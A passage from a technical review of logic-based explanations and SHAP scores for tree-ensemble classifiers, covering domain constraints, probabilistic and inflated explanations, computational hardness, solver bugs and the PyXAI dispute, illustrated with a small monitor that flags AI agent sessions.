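| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 |

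The paper concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs, which fits the results for coil2000 and the digits but not those for iris or mux6. For the dna data, agreement rises from 0.17 to 0.43 if SHAP's features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores. The paper also describes as surprising the fact that agreement never reaches 1. If the calculation stops at the fifth place, as its settings suggest, two identical lists would get 0.97, the highest value in the results.

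Low agreement between SHAP and nuSHAP does not by itself show that SHAP is wrong, because the comparison uses nuSHAP as the standard and the two programs measure different things. Ties can lower agreement further. If only two features are relevant, nuSHAP gives all the others zero, so their order in the remaining places is arbitrary. A more direct test would check whether SHAP's top features contain an abductive explanation of the model's verdict.

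On the tabular datasets, nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per case on average, while SHAP took up to 28 seconds. But the researchers ran SHAP's general-purpose methods even on boosted trees, so these times are weak evidence of how nuSHAP's speed compares with TreeSHAP's.

### Combining abductive explanations into scores

Another approach computes scores from the complete list of abductive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva suggested ranking features by how often they occur in the list, with more weight for shorter explanations. According to Létoffé and colleagues, Biradar and others have since adapted several measures of voting power for the same purpose.

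Two simple rules from voting theory show how much the choice matters. The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain each feature. The Deegan–Packel index splits credit equally among the explanations, then splits each explanation's share equally among its features.

The meningitis case in which location scored zero has four abductive explanations:

- petechiae
- age over five and neck stiffness
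- age over five and no vomiting
- age over five, urban location, seizures and headache.

They lead to these scores:

| Feature | SHAP score | Number of explanations | Equal split | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petechiae | 0.137 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.574 |
| Age over five | 0.117 | 3 | 0.313 | 0.257 |
| Neck stiffness | 0.012 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.074 |
| No vomiting | 0.012 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.074 |
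| Seizures | 0.002 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| Headache | 0.002 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| Urban location | 0 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| Sex | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No coma | −0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores based on abductive explanations give zero to the patient's sex and the absence of coma, which are irrelevant, but they rank different features first. Age comes first under both voting rules because it appears in three of the four explanations. Petechiae comes first in the corrected scores because it is enough on its own to force the verdict, so it often completes a sufficient set before age can. SHAP also ranks petechiae first.

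Marques-Silva and colleagues object that the rival measures aren't Shapley values and can also give unsatisfactory results. But the table contains no error that would settle the disagreement, because the rules reflect different ideas of importance. The practical drawback of the voting rules is that they need every abductive explanation, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the number of features.

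When the list of explanations is as short as this one, a reviewer can read it and see immediately that the rash alone guarantees the diagnosis, which no column of scores shows.

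## Which inputs the guarantee should cover

Abductive explanations, and the scores built from them, are defined over every point in the feature space, including those that no real system could produce. A set of features is insufficient if even one impossible record has the same values for those features but gets a different verdict. An explanation may therefore include some features only to exclude such records.

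Suppose the credentials file sits on a server that is not on the approved list, so an agent cannot read the file (B) without also contacting an unknown host (A). The abductive explanation of the midday alert is still {A, B}, because the solver finds a counterexample to {B}: a daytime session in which the agent reads the file but contacts no unknown host. That session would get only one vote and would not trigger an alert, but it cannot happen.

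SHAP with independent draws has the same problem. With B fixed at 1, it samples A from the background independently of B. If half of the background sessions involve an unknown host, half of the sampled inputs combine B=1 with A=0. The expected output is then 0.75, although every possible session with B=1 raises an alert. The impossible daytime session that keeps A in the abductive explanation also lowers B's SHAP value.

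In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue that ignoring facts about which inputs can occur makes formal explanations too long and heuristic ones prone to error. They also found that explanations from SHAP, LIME and Anchor can look considerably more correct when the check excludes impossible counterexamples. The high failure rates that Ignatiev and colleagues reported for LIME and Anchor may therefore overstate how often those tools mislead people about real cases.

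### Adding domain constraints

A *domain constraint* is a known fact about which combinations of feature values can occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so that these can never be counterexamples. Let φ(x) be true when x satisfies all the constraints. A set X of features is then sufficient under this condition:

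> For every point x in the feature space, if φ(x) is true and xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

If B can occur only with A, {B} meets this condition and is the only abductive explanation of the midday alert. The deletion algorithm stays the same, and the software only has to add the constraints to the formula it gives the solver.

If impossible inputs counted as "no alert", each one would be a possible counterexample, and Gorji and Rubin show that this produces the longest explanations. With their definition, every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is valid under the constraints, so adding constraints never forces a longer explanation. If one feature implies all the others, an explanation with every feature can shrink to that one feature. In a smaller example, a company's model shortlists a graduate who took courses in probability and AI but not logic. The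 explanation can leave out probability because it is a prerequisite for AI.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on boosted trees with 25 trees per class. The table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanation of each case.

| Dataset | Abductive, no constraints | Abductive, with constraints | Contrastive, no constraints | Contrastive, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
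| Adult (income) | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Contrastive explanations get larger because some features cannot change on their own. At midday, A cannot change to 0 while B stays at 1, so {A} is no longer a contrastive explanation and only {B} remains. The hitting-set duality between abductive and contrastive explanations still holds.

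### Explanations that name unused features

Constraints can also produce strange explanations. Yu and colleagues give an example with the same function as the three-feature monitor. If every session in office hours involves both an unknown host and the credentials file, then knowing that a session took place in office hours is enough to know that it raised an alert. {C} is therefore an abductive explanation of the midday alert, even though the tree for C voted against an alert.

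*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that an explanation may even include a feature that the model never uses. If a monitor tested only A, and B could occur only with A, {B} would be an abductive explanation of an alert on an input with both. SHAP with conditional draws can similarly credit unused features.

There can be very many such explanations. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier reads a single feature, which is on exactly when at least half of the other features are on. With 11 features, that means at least five of the other ten. If all 11 are on, any five of those ten form an abductive explanation. That gives 252 explanations, and the feature that the classifier reads is one more by itself.

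Cooper and Amgoud's remedy uses *coverage*, the set of possible cases to which an explanation applies. They reject a sufficient set if another covers all the same cases and more. In the 11-feature example, only the feature that the classifier reads remains. If every daytime session involves A and B, {C} covers only the midday session. {A} is also sufficient under that constraint and covers the midday session and two night sessions, so the rule rejects {C}. It keeps both {A} and {B} because each covers a session that the other doesn't.

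The coverage rule makes explanations harder to compute. To check that a set is sufficient, a solver has to show that no counterexample exists. Checking coverage also requires finding a reason to reject each rival set. This moves the problem from co-NP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete, a class that researchers believe is harder.

### When a constraint is wrong

Suppose an administrator now adds the credentials server to the approved list. An agent can then read the file during office hours without contacting an unknown host, and the monitor raises no alert. The explanation {B} still implies that reading the file forces an alert. This is wrong because the solver excluded this session, which is a counterexample.

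Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints always hold. Some are true by definition, such as the rule that a flow's total bytes equal the sum of the bytes sent in each direction. Others describe how the system or its users usually behave, which can change, and an adversary may break them on purpose.

Yu and colleagues extract constraints automatically by searching for if-then rules with no exceptions in the training data. On unseen records, the rules held about 99% of the time on average. However, their program found nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, even when it considered only short ones, and an explanation that uses several rules can fail if any one of them is wrong.

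Their program therefore also lists the rules behind each explanation. It removes the rules one at a time and keeps those the proof needs. For the midday alert, a reviewer would see {B} with the rule "if B then A", and could check whether the server is still off the approved list.

An explanation that software has checked only against a sample rests on a much stronger assumption, which Cooper and Amgoud describe as an added constraint that no cases exist outside the sample. The program nuSHAP checks only against a sample when it estimates corrected scores. Cooper and Amgoud illustrate the danger with a classifier of mammals. A sample might support the explanations that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk and that an eagle is a non-mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply opposite verdicts for it.

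### Allowing a small chance of a different verdict

A *probabilistic* abductive explanation doesn't need a list of impossible inputs, because it tolerates some counterexamples. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, accept a set X of features if the probability of the same verdict reaches a chosen threshold δ:

> Pr( κ(x) = κ(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X ) ≥ δ

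They assume that the features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. The probability is then the share of matching points that have the same verdict. If A is fixed at 1, three of the four matching points raise an alert, so the probability for {A} is 75%. If B and C are still independent but each is on only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 19%.

Both figures appeared in the SHAP calculation with two backgrounds, because SHAP's characteristic function is this same probability when the output is 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. An analyst who sets δ at 75% would accept {A} against the first background and reject it against the second. The relaxed guarantee therefore depends on a background distribution, as SHAP scores do. If that distribution treats the features as independent, the probability also includes inputs that cannot occur.

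Minimal sets are harder to find here because fixing another feature can lower the probability of an alert. If each feature is on half the time, fixing {A} gives an alert 75% of the time, but fixing {A, C} gives an alert only 50% of the time, because fixing C at 0 excludes the night sessions. For an ordinary abductive explanation, fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, and the deletion algorithm relies on this.

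With a threshold of 70%, that algorithm runs as follows on the midday alert:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Chance of an alert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B=1, C=0 | 50% | Keep A |
| B | A=1, C=0 | 50% | Keep B |
| C | A=1, B=1 | 100% | Drop C |

The result is {A, B}, although {A} or {B} would have been enough. A second pass would correct this. Izza and colleagues aim for *locally minimal* sets, from which no single feature can be removed, but their published procedure makes only one pass, so it can also stop too early. Even a locally minimal set may contain a smaller acceptable set, since removing two features together can leave an acceptable set even when removing either one alone does not. To rule this out, a program may have to check every subset.

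Each check also requires counting the points with the same verdict instead of looking for one counterexample. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) estimate the probability for random forests by sampling. By the bound they use, about 18,400 random points are enough to estimate one probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Their program can start from an ordinary abductive explanation and try to remove the least important features first.

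Tests on 17 datasets used a probability threshold of 95%. The average explanation shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9 for radar signals from the ionosphere, and from 12.3 to 3.2 for German credit data. The smallest reduction was on an artificial parity problem, from 6.8 to 6.4. Average times ranged from 0.13 to 6.59 seconds. These are large gains in readability, but the probabilities are estimated over evenly distributed inputs, so they do not measure how often the verdict would stay the same in a real network.

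### Guarantees near the case

A *distance-restricted* explanation keeps the absolute guarantee but applies it only to inputs close to the present case. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* defines a set X of features as sufficient within a distance ε under this condition:

> For every point x within distance ε of v, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

An ordinary abductive explanation is the special case with no limit on distance. Suppose distance is the number of features that change, and the limit ε is 1. At midday, changing either A or B stops the alert, so the explanation is still {A, B}. At night, any single change still leaves two votes, which is enough for an alert, so no feature needs to stay fixed and the explanation is the empty set. If ε is 2, the night explanations have two features again.

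The empty set is sufficient exactly when no adversarial example lies within the distance, so programs that search for adversarial examples can also compute these explanations. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) extends the approach to contrastive explanations. It also lists explanations of both kinds and uses them to compute importance scores for the features.

Choosing a distance is difficult when a monitor's features have different units, because someone has to decide how many bytes count as much as one second. An input close to the case can also be impossible. For example, changing a flow's total byte count by one without changing the count for either direction produces an impossible record. The guarantee also doesn't cover an intruder who changes the traffic by more than ε.

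### Ranges instead of exact values

Inflated explanations apply to more cases because they give sets or ranges instead of exact values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) computes them from an abductive explanation. The verdict must stay the same for every combination of values in these sets or ranges, and no set or range can be widened further without losing the guarantee.

*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) gives an example of a feature with named values, blood type. A classifier labels a patient as susceptible to a disease. The ordinary explanation is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A. The broader one is that she is at least 55 and has type A or B, which shows that the decision doesn't depend on her having type A rather than B.

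They improve contrastive explanations in a similar way. The patient's weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation, but only some changes to them reverse the verdict. For example, changing to normal weight and type O reverses it, but changing to underweight and type AB does not. Their version identifies type O as the blood type that reverses the verdict with either change in weight.

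A case can have several inflated explanations because widening one range may prevent the program from widening another. Suppose a monitor adds points for the size and length of a transfer and raises an alert when the total reaches three.

| Points | Megabytes (0 to 100) | Minutes (0 to 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 50 | Under 20 |
| 1 | 50 to 90 | 20 to 30 |
| 2 | Over 90 | Over 30 |

A transfer of 95 megabytes that takes 40 minutes gets four points. One inflated explanation is "at least 50 megabytes and over 30 minutes", and another is "over 90 megabytes and at least 20 minutes". Both guarantee an alert, but the first covers 25% of the feature space and the second about 7%.

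In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) look for the explanation with the greatest coverage. Since a tree's output changes only at its thresholds, their program can treat each interval between thresholds as a single value. The program picks the largest region it hasn't yet ruled out, and a solver looks for a counterexample inside that region. If the solver finds one, the program excludes every region that contains the counterexample and tries again. The first region without a counterexample is the most general explanation.

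They compared these with ordinary inflated explanations on 12 numerical datasets, none with more than 21 features:

| Measure | Random forests | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average coverage | 1.02 to 10.7 times | 1.01 to 13.3 times |
| Average time, ordinary inflated explanation | 0.08 to 0.87 seconds | 0.07 to 6.88 seconds |
| Average time, most general explanation | 0.14 to 196 seconds | 0.18 to 84 seconds |

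For boosted trees on a thyroid dataset, average coverage rose from 1.34% of the feature space to 17.77%. Explanations on most datasets stayed about the same length, but those for a forest that classifies wines fell from 11.2 features to 4.3. That forest also took the longest, more than three minutes per case with the fastest version, which uses integer programming, although it had only 13 features. Other versions ran out of time on some forests.

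Coverage measured this way weights all parts of the feature space equally, so a large region may consist mostly of records that no network produces. The same paper offers a second measure, based on the share of training records in each range, but this measure still multiplies the shares for separate features as though the features were independent.

Ordinary inflated explanations may be a better choice when a team has many alerts to process. The 2023 method widens each range step by step, and *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) proposes a more efficient method that finds the limits by solving a sequence of optimisation problems.

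### The score behind an alert

All these explanations guarantee only the verdict, but security teams often rank alerts by the monitor's score. In the boosted version of the three-feature monitor, the midday alert has a total of +1 and the night alert has a total of +3. {A, B} explains both alerts, so it can't show why the night alert ranks higher. SHAP scores for the total show this because they add up to the difference between the total and its average.

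*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) extends abductive explanations to the score for boosted trees with two classes. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the sum of the trees' outputs, S, into a confidence between 0 and 1, so a sum of zero, the threshold between the two verdicts, gives a confidence of 0.5. The *minimum confidence threshold* of an explanation is the lowest score among all inputs that match it. A solver finds it by minimising S while the features in the explanation stay fixed.

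The night alert has a confidence of 0.95. With A and B fixed, the total can fall to +1 if C changes, so {A, B} guarantees a confidence of only 0.73. Guaranteeing 0.95 requires fixing all three features.

Chagas and colleagues change the test in the deletion algorithm to compute an explanation with a stronger guarantee. The algorithm drops a feature only if the lowest possible score stays above a level the user chose. Minimality is easier to achieve here than for probabilistic explanations, because fixing another feature can never reduce the lowest score.

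They trained XGBoost models on four datasets and explained 100 randomly chosen cases from each class. These are the averages for the positive class, with the stricter version guaranteeing at least 75% of each case's own total:

| Dataset | Features in the dataset | Confidence of the cases | Guaranteed by a plain explanation | Features used | Guaranteed by the stricter version | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
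| MAGIC (telescope data) | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.81 | 5.29 |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 0.84 | 6.69 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 8.03 |
| Spambase (email) | 57 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.25 | 0.89 | 19.12 |

The plain explanations for Spambase guarantee little more than the verdict. A reader who sees a confidence of 0.92 next to such an explanation could easily assume that the listed features account for that confidence. Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest because six extra features are only about 10% of the 57 available, but they make the explanation 44% longer for the reader.

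In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the program found a stronger guarantee with the same number of features. An explanation with a stronger guarantee can also use different features. For one person in the income data, a five-feature explanation guaranteed a confidence of 0.51, while a six-feature one guaranteed 0.89. The six-feature explanation dropped age and occupation and added marital status, working hours and capital losses.

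## Whether exact explanations can be computed and the software trusted

All of these guarantees depend on a program searching for a counterexample and finding none. For a tree ensemble, the search could take too long to be practical, and its result could also be wrong. Programs that compute SHAP scores have similar problems.

### Why one tree is easy and a hundred are hard

For a single decision tree, a program can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient. It checks whether the fixed values rule out the path to each leaf with the opposite verdict. If they rule out every such path, there is no counterexample and the set is sufficient. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 of these checks for each feature that the deletion algorithm tests.

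In an ensemble, a counterexample is a single input that reaches leaves in many trees that together change the prediction. A hundred trees with ten leaves each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible, for example because they require a flow to last both more and less than 20 seconds, but the program has to determine which.

Izza and Marques-Silva proved in 2021 that deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a random forest's prediction is Dᴾ-complete, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that works for every forest. In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza and colleagues extend the result to boosted trees and to forests with weighted votes.

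A problem in the class Dᴾ combines two questions, which here are whether every feature in the set is necessary and whether the set is sufficient. One counterexample per feature makes it easy to confirm that every feature is necessary. A single counterexample shows that the set is not sufficient, but nobody knows of equally short evidence that would always confirm that the set is sufficient.

The proof turns a logical formula into a forest. Take the formula for the three-feature monitor:

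> (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

The forest has one tree for each bracket, which votes for an alert only when that bracket is true. It also has trees that always vote for an alert, one fewer than the number of brackets. With three brackets, the forest has five trees, two of which always vote for an alert, so one true bracket is enough for a majority. The forest therefore raises an alert exactly when the formula is true. Recognising the prime implicants of long formulas like this is known to be Dᴾ-complete, so recognising the abductive explanations of forests is at least as hard.

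This worst-case result doesn't predict how long a particular monitor will take, but it does mean that a security team should set a time limit. If the solver runs out of time while testing a feature, the program can keep that feature and move on. The final set will still be sufficient, though it may include an unnecessary feature.

### Models with fast exact explanations

The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) states that computing exact explanations is NP-hard for tree ensembles but takes polynomial time for some models, "such as decision trees and lists". The polynomial-time claim is right for decision trees but not for all decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules. The formula above is equivalent to a list that starts "if A and B, alert" and ends "otherwise, no alert". Once rules can have three or more conditions, long lists of this kind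 are hard to explain for the same reason forests are.

Exact explanations are easy to compute for linear models. Each free feature can lower the total by a known amount, whatever the other features are, so the program only has to add up those amounts. Izza and colleagues also list naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply a separate probability for each feature, as an easy case. The monitor that Pan and colleagues built for web agents uses logistic regression on 31 features, so exact explanations of its alerts would take almost no time. The same method works for an ensemble in which each tree tests only one feature, such as the three-feature monitor.

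Some fast methods for larger ensembles don't guarantee a minimal explanation. Izza and colleagues describe one for boosted trees, by Audemard and others, which assumes that every tree could reach its worst leaf for the verdict at the same time. If the verdict would still hold, the method can safely leave the feature being tested out of the explanation. But a single input often can't reach all those leaves, so the method may keep unnecessary features, and it sometimes returns all of them. Izza and colleagues recommend it only as a first step before an exact method.

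### Turning votes and scores into logic

The translation into logic replaces each number with the interval between thresholds that contains it. In the iris model, the trees compare petal length with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, which gives five intervals.

For a random forest with majority voting, Izza and colleagues use a *SAT solver*, which handles formulas whose variables are all either true or false. The formula has four parts:

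- The thresholds are consistent, so a petal shorter than 2.45 is also shorter than 3.
- Each path through a tree leads to that tree's vote.
- The fixed features stay in their present intervals.
- The other verdict gets enough votes to win.

For the midday alert with A and B fixed, the last part of the formula requires two votes against an alert, but only the tree for C can cast one. The solver therefore finds no solution, which proves that {A, B} is sufficient. With an even number of trees, the formula also needs a rule for ties. In a forest of 100 trees, the verdict that wins ties takes 51 votes to overturn, while the other takes 50.

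The scores in boosted trees are decimals, and a formula that adds them up can become very large. Izza and colleagues instead use a *MaxSAT solver*, which looks for the solution with the highest score, to compute the largest lead a rival class could have over the predicted one. For the iris flower with only its petal length fixed, this lead is −0.08159, which is negative, so there is no counterexample.

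Only the sign of the lead matters, so the solver can stop as soon as it has determined the sign. It also reuses information from earlier checks, which made computing explanations 2.6 times faster on average. An older approach uses an *SMT solver*, which can do arithmetic with real numbers directly.

The tests of these methods ran on a laptop and used up to 31 public datasets with at most 64 features and 11 classes. For forests of 100 trees with depths of three to six, the average time per abductive explanation was under a second on all but two datasets, and the slowest dataset averaged 2.78 seconds. For boosted trees with 50 trees per class, the MaxSAT version averaged 3.2 seconds and never took more than 42 seconds. The SMT version averaged 16.7 seconds and once took almost 25 minutes.

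*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports similar times for ensembles with 50 trees per class. Its program explained all 3,755 cases within the limit of five minutes each, taking 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds. The average is higher than the median because a few cases took much longer than the rest.

The same kind of formula can also check a whole monitor. If the formula contains two copies of a forest, a solver can search for two inputs that differ only in certain features but get different verdicts. Izza and colleagues did this for race, gender and age in four models that classify people. Each check took less than half a second, and three of the four models had such a pair. A security team could use this to check whether a monitor's verdict ever depends on which team started an agent.

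Tree depth is the main limit on computing exact explanations. Izza and colleagues recommend their approach for models with up to 100 trees per class, each up to six levels deep. They expect the formulas to become unmanageable at a depth of about eight to ten, regardless of the solver. The XGBoost monitor for 5G traffic has trees up to ten levels deep, which is deeper than they recommend.

### Checking ranges instead of formulas

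*Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) avoids these formulas by using *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. The paper's tool, which builds on a verifier called VoTE, lets each free feature take its full range and finds the lowest and highest score that each tree can give. It then adds up the lows and the highs separately to get a range for the total score. If that whole range is on one side of the alert threshold, the check is finished. Otherwise, the tool splits the inputs according to the leaves of one tree and checks each part separately.

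One of their examples is a classifier of Android apps with three trees and six yes/no features, one for each permission an app might request. An app that requests all six totals 0.03, just above the malware threshold of zero. The table shows how the tool checks whether four of the permissions, excluding "install packages" and "read contacts", would be enough for that verdict.

| Install packages | Read contacts | Range of the total, roughly | Result |
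|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes or no | −0.5 to 0.7 | Undecided, so split on the first tree |
| Yes | Yes or no | 0.03 to 0.7 | Always malware |
| No | Yes or no | −0.5 to 0.2 | Undecided, so split on the second tree |
| No | Yes | −0.5 | Not malware |

The last row is a counterexample, so the four permissions are not sufficient. The first range is computed as if each tree could reach its worst leaf independently of the others, as in the fast method for boosted trees. Splitting makes the method exact because after enough splits each tree can reach only one leaf.

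Törnblom and colleagues compared their tool with the SMT and MaxSAT methods on 21 boosted-tree models and up to 200 predictions for each. These are the average times in seconds for four of the slower models, with the longest time in brackets:

| Dataset | Features | Classes | SMT | MaxSAT | Abstract interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | 0.53 (7.59) | 0.42 (0.65) | under 0.01 (0.02) |
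| Spambase (email) | 57 | 2 | 2.87 (57.2) | 6.20 (20.2) | 0.03 (1.00) |
| Pendigits (handwriting) | 16 | 10 | 281 (4,773) | 10.6 (18.4) | 0.08 (0.52) |
| Texture | 40 | 11 | 60.7 (604) | 15.5 (27.5) | 0.13 (1.39) |

Explaining all 3,665 predictions took 2.6 hours with MaxSAT and 58 seconds with abstract interpretation. When Törnblom and colleagues trained deeper trees, with a maximum depth between six and eight, the explanations took 56 hours with MaxSAT and 81 seconds with abstract interpretation, or about 0.02 seconds per explanation for the latter.

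These results cast doubt on Izza and colleagues' conclusion that MaxSAT is the "method of choice" for tree ensembles. The depth limit they describe comes from the formulas, not from the trees. The hardness theorem still applies to abstract interpretation, which in the worst case has to split the inputs an enormous number of times, but the models in this comparison were far from that worst case.

### The shortest explanation and the full list

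A reviewer may want the shortest abductive explanation, which is harder to find than a minimal one. Törnblom and colleagues developed an algorithm that keeps the shortest explanation found so far and skips candidates that can't improve on it. With a limit of one hour per prediction, it solved 99.97% of the cases in a total of 19 hours. A method based on hitting sets took 51 hours and solved 99.79%.

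Finding the smallest contrastive explanation also takes extra time. For forests with weighted votes, Izza and colleagues found that this search cut the average length from 3.31 features to 1.66 but raised the average time from 3.5 seconds to 18.1. For boosted trees, the length fell from 1.88 to 1.52 and the time rose from 1.3 seconds to 4.3. A security team has to accept these longer times if it wants to know how many features an evader must change, because that requires the smallest explanation.

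Listing every abductive explanation is much less practical. Törnblom and colleagues did so for about 89% of their predictions, which took 511 hours of processor time. One prediction by the sonar model had 576,834 explanations, and the email model averaged about 37,000 per prediction. A customer who suspects a supplier of choosing a convenient explanation can ask for the full list, but couldn't read one that long. Asking whether any explanation includes a particular feature, such as the credentials file, would be more practical.

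*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) found a similar gap between single trees and forests. It compared its logic-based method with PyXAI, a widely available program for explaining tree models. Both listed all the contrastive explanations for every single-tree task. For random forests, PyXAI finished 42.6% of the tasks within the time limit, and the new method finished 6.4%.

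### Mistakes in the translation

Törnblom and colleagues were surprised by how fast their tool was, so they compared its explanations with those from the SMT method. They found two differences. In both cases the SMT explanation was wrong, because their tool had a counterexample that XGBoost itself classified differently.

They suspect the cause was rounding. XGBoost adds scores as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, whereas the SMT method treats them as exact real numbers. If a total is very close to the threshold, the two sums can fall on opposite sides of it. The proof may then be correct for the trees under exact arithmetic but wrong for the program that raises the alerts.

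Two errors in several thousand explanations is a low rate, but it shows that a formal method can be wrong without any warning sign. The faulty tool, XReason, came from Ignatiev and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of formal explanations.

### The dispute over PyXAI

In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* that PyXAI produced incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they tested. Some abductive explanations were insufficient, and others were sufficient but contained unnecessary features. They found similar problems with contrastive explanations.

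PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. They admit that PyXAI handled ties in random forests incorrectly, which led to some wrong explanations, and they have fixed the mistake. They say such cases seem uncommon and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees. But they attribute most of the discrepancies to a difference in definitions.

PyXAI explains a verdict with the conditions in the trees, such as "A is above 5", and not with the exact values of the features. The developers give an example with a number A and a yes/no feature B. The model gives a positive verdict when this formula is true:

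> (A > 5 and A ≤ 30) or (A > 5 and B = 0)

The case to explain has A = 25 and B = 0. The two definitions lead to these explanations:

| | Exact feature values | Conditions in the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | A = 25 | A > 5 and A ≤ 30; or A > 5 and B = 0 |
| Contrastive | Change A | Change A to 5 or less; or change A to more than 30 and B to 1 |

The feature B is unnecessary in "A > 5 and B = 0" under the first definition, because A = 25 guarantees the verdict without it. Both parts are necessary under the second definition, because "A > 5" alone doesn't guarantee the verdict.

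The conditions can also be more useful. Suppose the model decides whether a patient can take a drug, and A is the patient's age. "The patient is 25" looks harmless, but a doctor who reads "older than 5" may notice that the model would approve the drug for children. A doctor told only to "change A" also can't tell that a change from 25 to 26 would have no effect. Inflated explanations have the same advantages over exact values.

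The developers also object that the tests left out the *domain theory*, which specifies how the conditions are related, for example that any number above 30 is also above 5. Without this information, a contrastive explanation can rely on an impossible change. The developers say two of the wrong contrastive explanations disappear when PyXAI uses the domain theory as intended.

This is a good defence of the explanations with unnecessary features and of some of the contrastive ones, but not of the insufficient abductive ones. If "A > 5 and B = 0" forces a verdict, then A = 25 and B = 0 must force it too. Leaving out the domain theory can't explain the insufficiency either, because the solver then has more counterexamples to rule out. The insufficient explanations must therefore come from real errors, such as the one with ties. Rerunning the tests on the corrected version would show whether that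 error accounts for all of them.

Izza and colleagues excluded PyXAI from the comparison in their March 2026 paper because of these findings. All four critics co-wrote that paper, which presents tools that compete with PyXAI, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Proofs that someone else can check

Solvers can also have bugs. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* describes a 100-hour test that generated millions of problems and found new failures in almost all of the 43 MaxSAT solvers it examined. Some solvers crashed, which a user would notice. Others gave incorrect bounds on the best score, which in an explainer could make an insufficient set look sufficient. Because the problems were designed to make solvers fail, the test doesn't show how often this would happen with formulas from real monitors.

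Whoever uses an explanation can avoid having to trust the solver by asking for evidence. For {A, B} at midday, the evidence would have two parts:

- a counterexample for each feature: A=0, B=1, C=0 shows that A is necessary, and A=1, B=0, C=0 shows that B is
- a proof that no input with A=1 and B=1 avoids an alert.

Anyone can check the counterexamples by running the monitor on them. The proof is harder to check, but many SAT solvers can write out every step, which a much smaller program can then verify. Some MaxSAT solvers also produce such certificates. The 100-hour test found failures in three of these solvers as well, but a separate checker should reject a faulty certificate.

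The errors with ties and rounding occurred before the solver ran, so a certificate would not have prevented them. If the formula describes the monitor incorrectly, a valid proof about the formula is not reliable evidence about the monitor. A *certified explainer* would partly solve this problem, because its developers would also prove that the translation from trees to logic is correct. Their description of the monitor would still have to include its tie rule and how it rounds numbers.

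A less demanding safeguard is to check each explanation with a second tool that works differently, as Törnblom and colleagues did. This requires only one sufficiency check per explanation, and their tool usually completes a whole series of such checks in a fraction of a second. If the tools disagree, running the monitor on the proposed counterexample shows which one is wrong.

### Errors and variants in SHAP

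Exact SHAP scores for an alert are much harder to compute than TreeSHAP's scores for the trees' total. The scores for an alert add up to 1 minus the average output, so computing them also gives the share of background inputs that would raise an alert. If all inputs are equally likely, finding that share means counting all the points in the feature space that raise an alert. For forests built from formulas, computer scientists believe this counting is even harder than finding a single counterexample.

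Programs that sample avoid the full calculation but introduce random error. For the midday alert against the 50% background, an average over 100 random orders typically misses A's exact score of 1/3 by about 0.012, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. A and B have equal exact scores, so chance largely determines which one the program lists first.

TreeSHAP has no sampling error of this kind, but it comes in different versions. One fills in unknown features from background records. Another, often called *path-dependent*, uses only the share of training records that followed each branch, and it can give different scores for two trees that always produce the same output.

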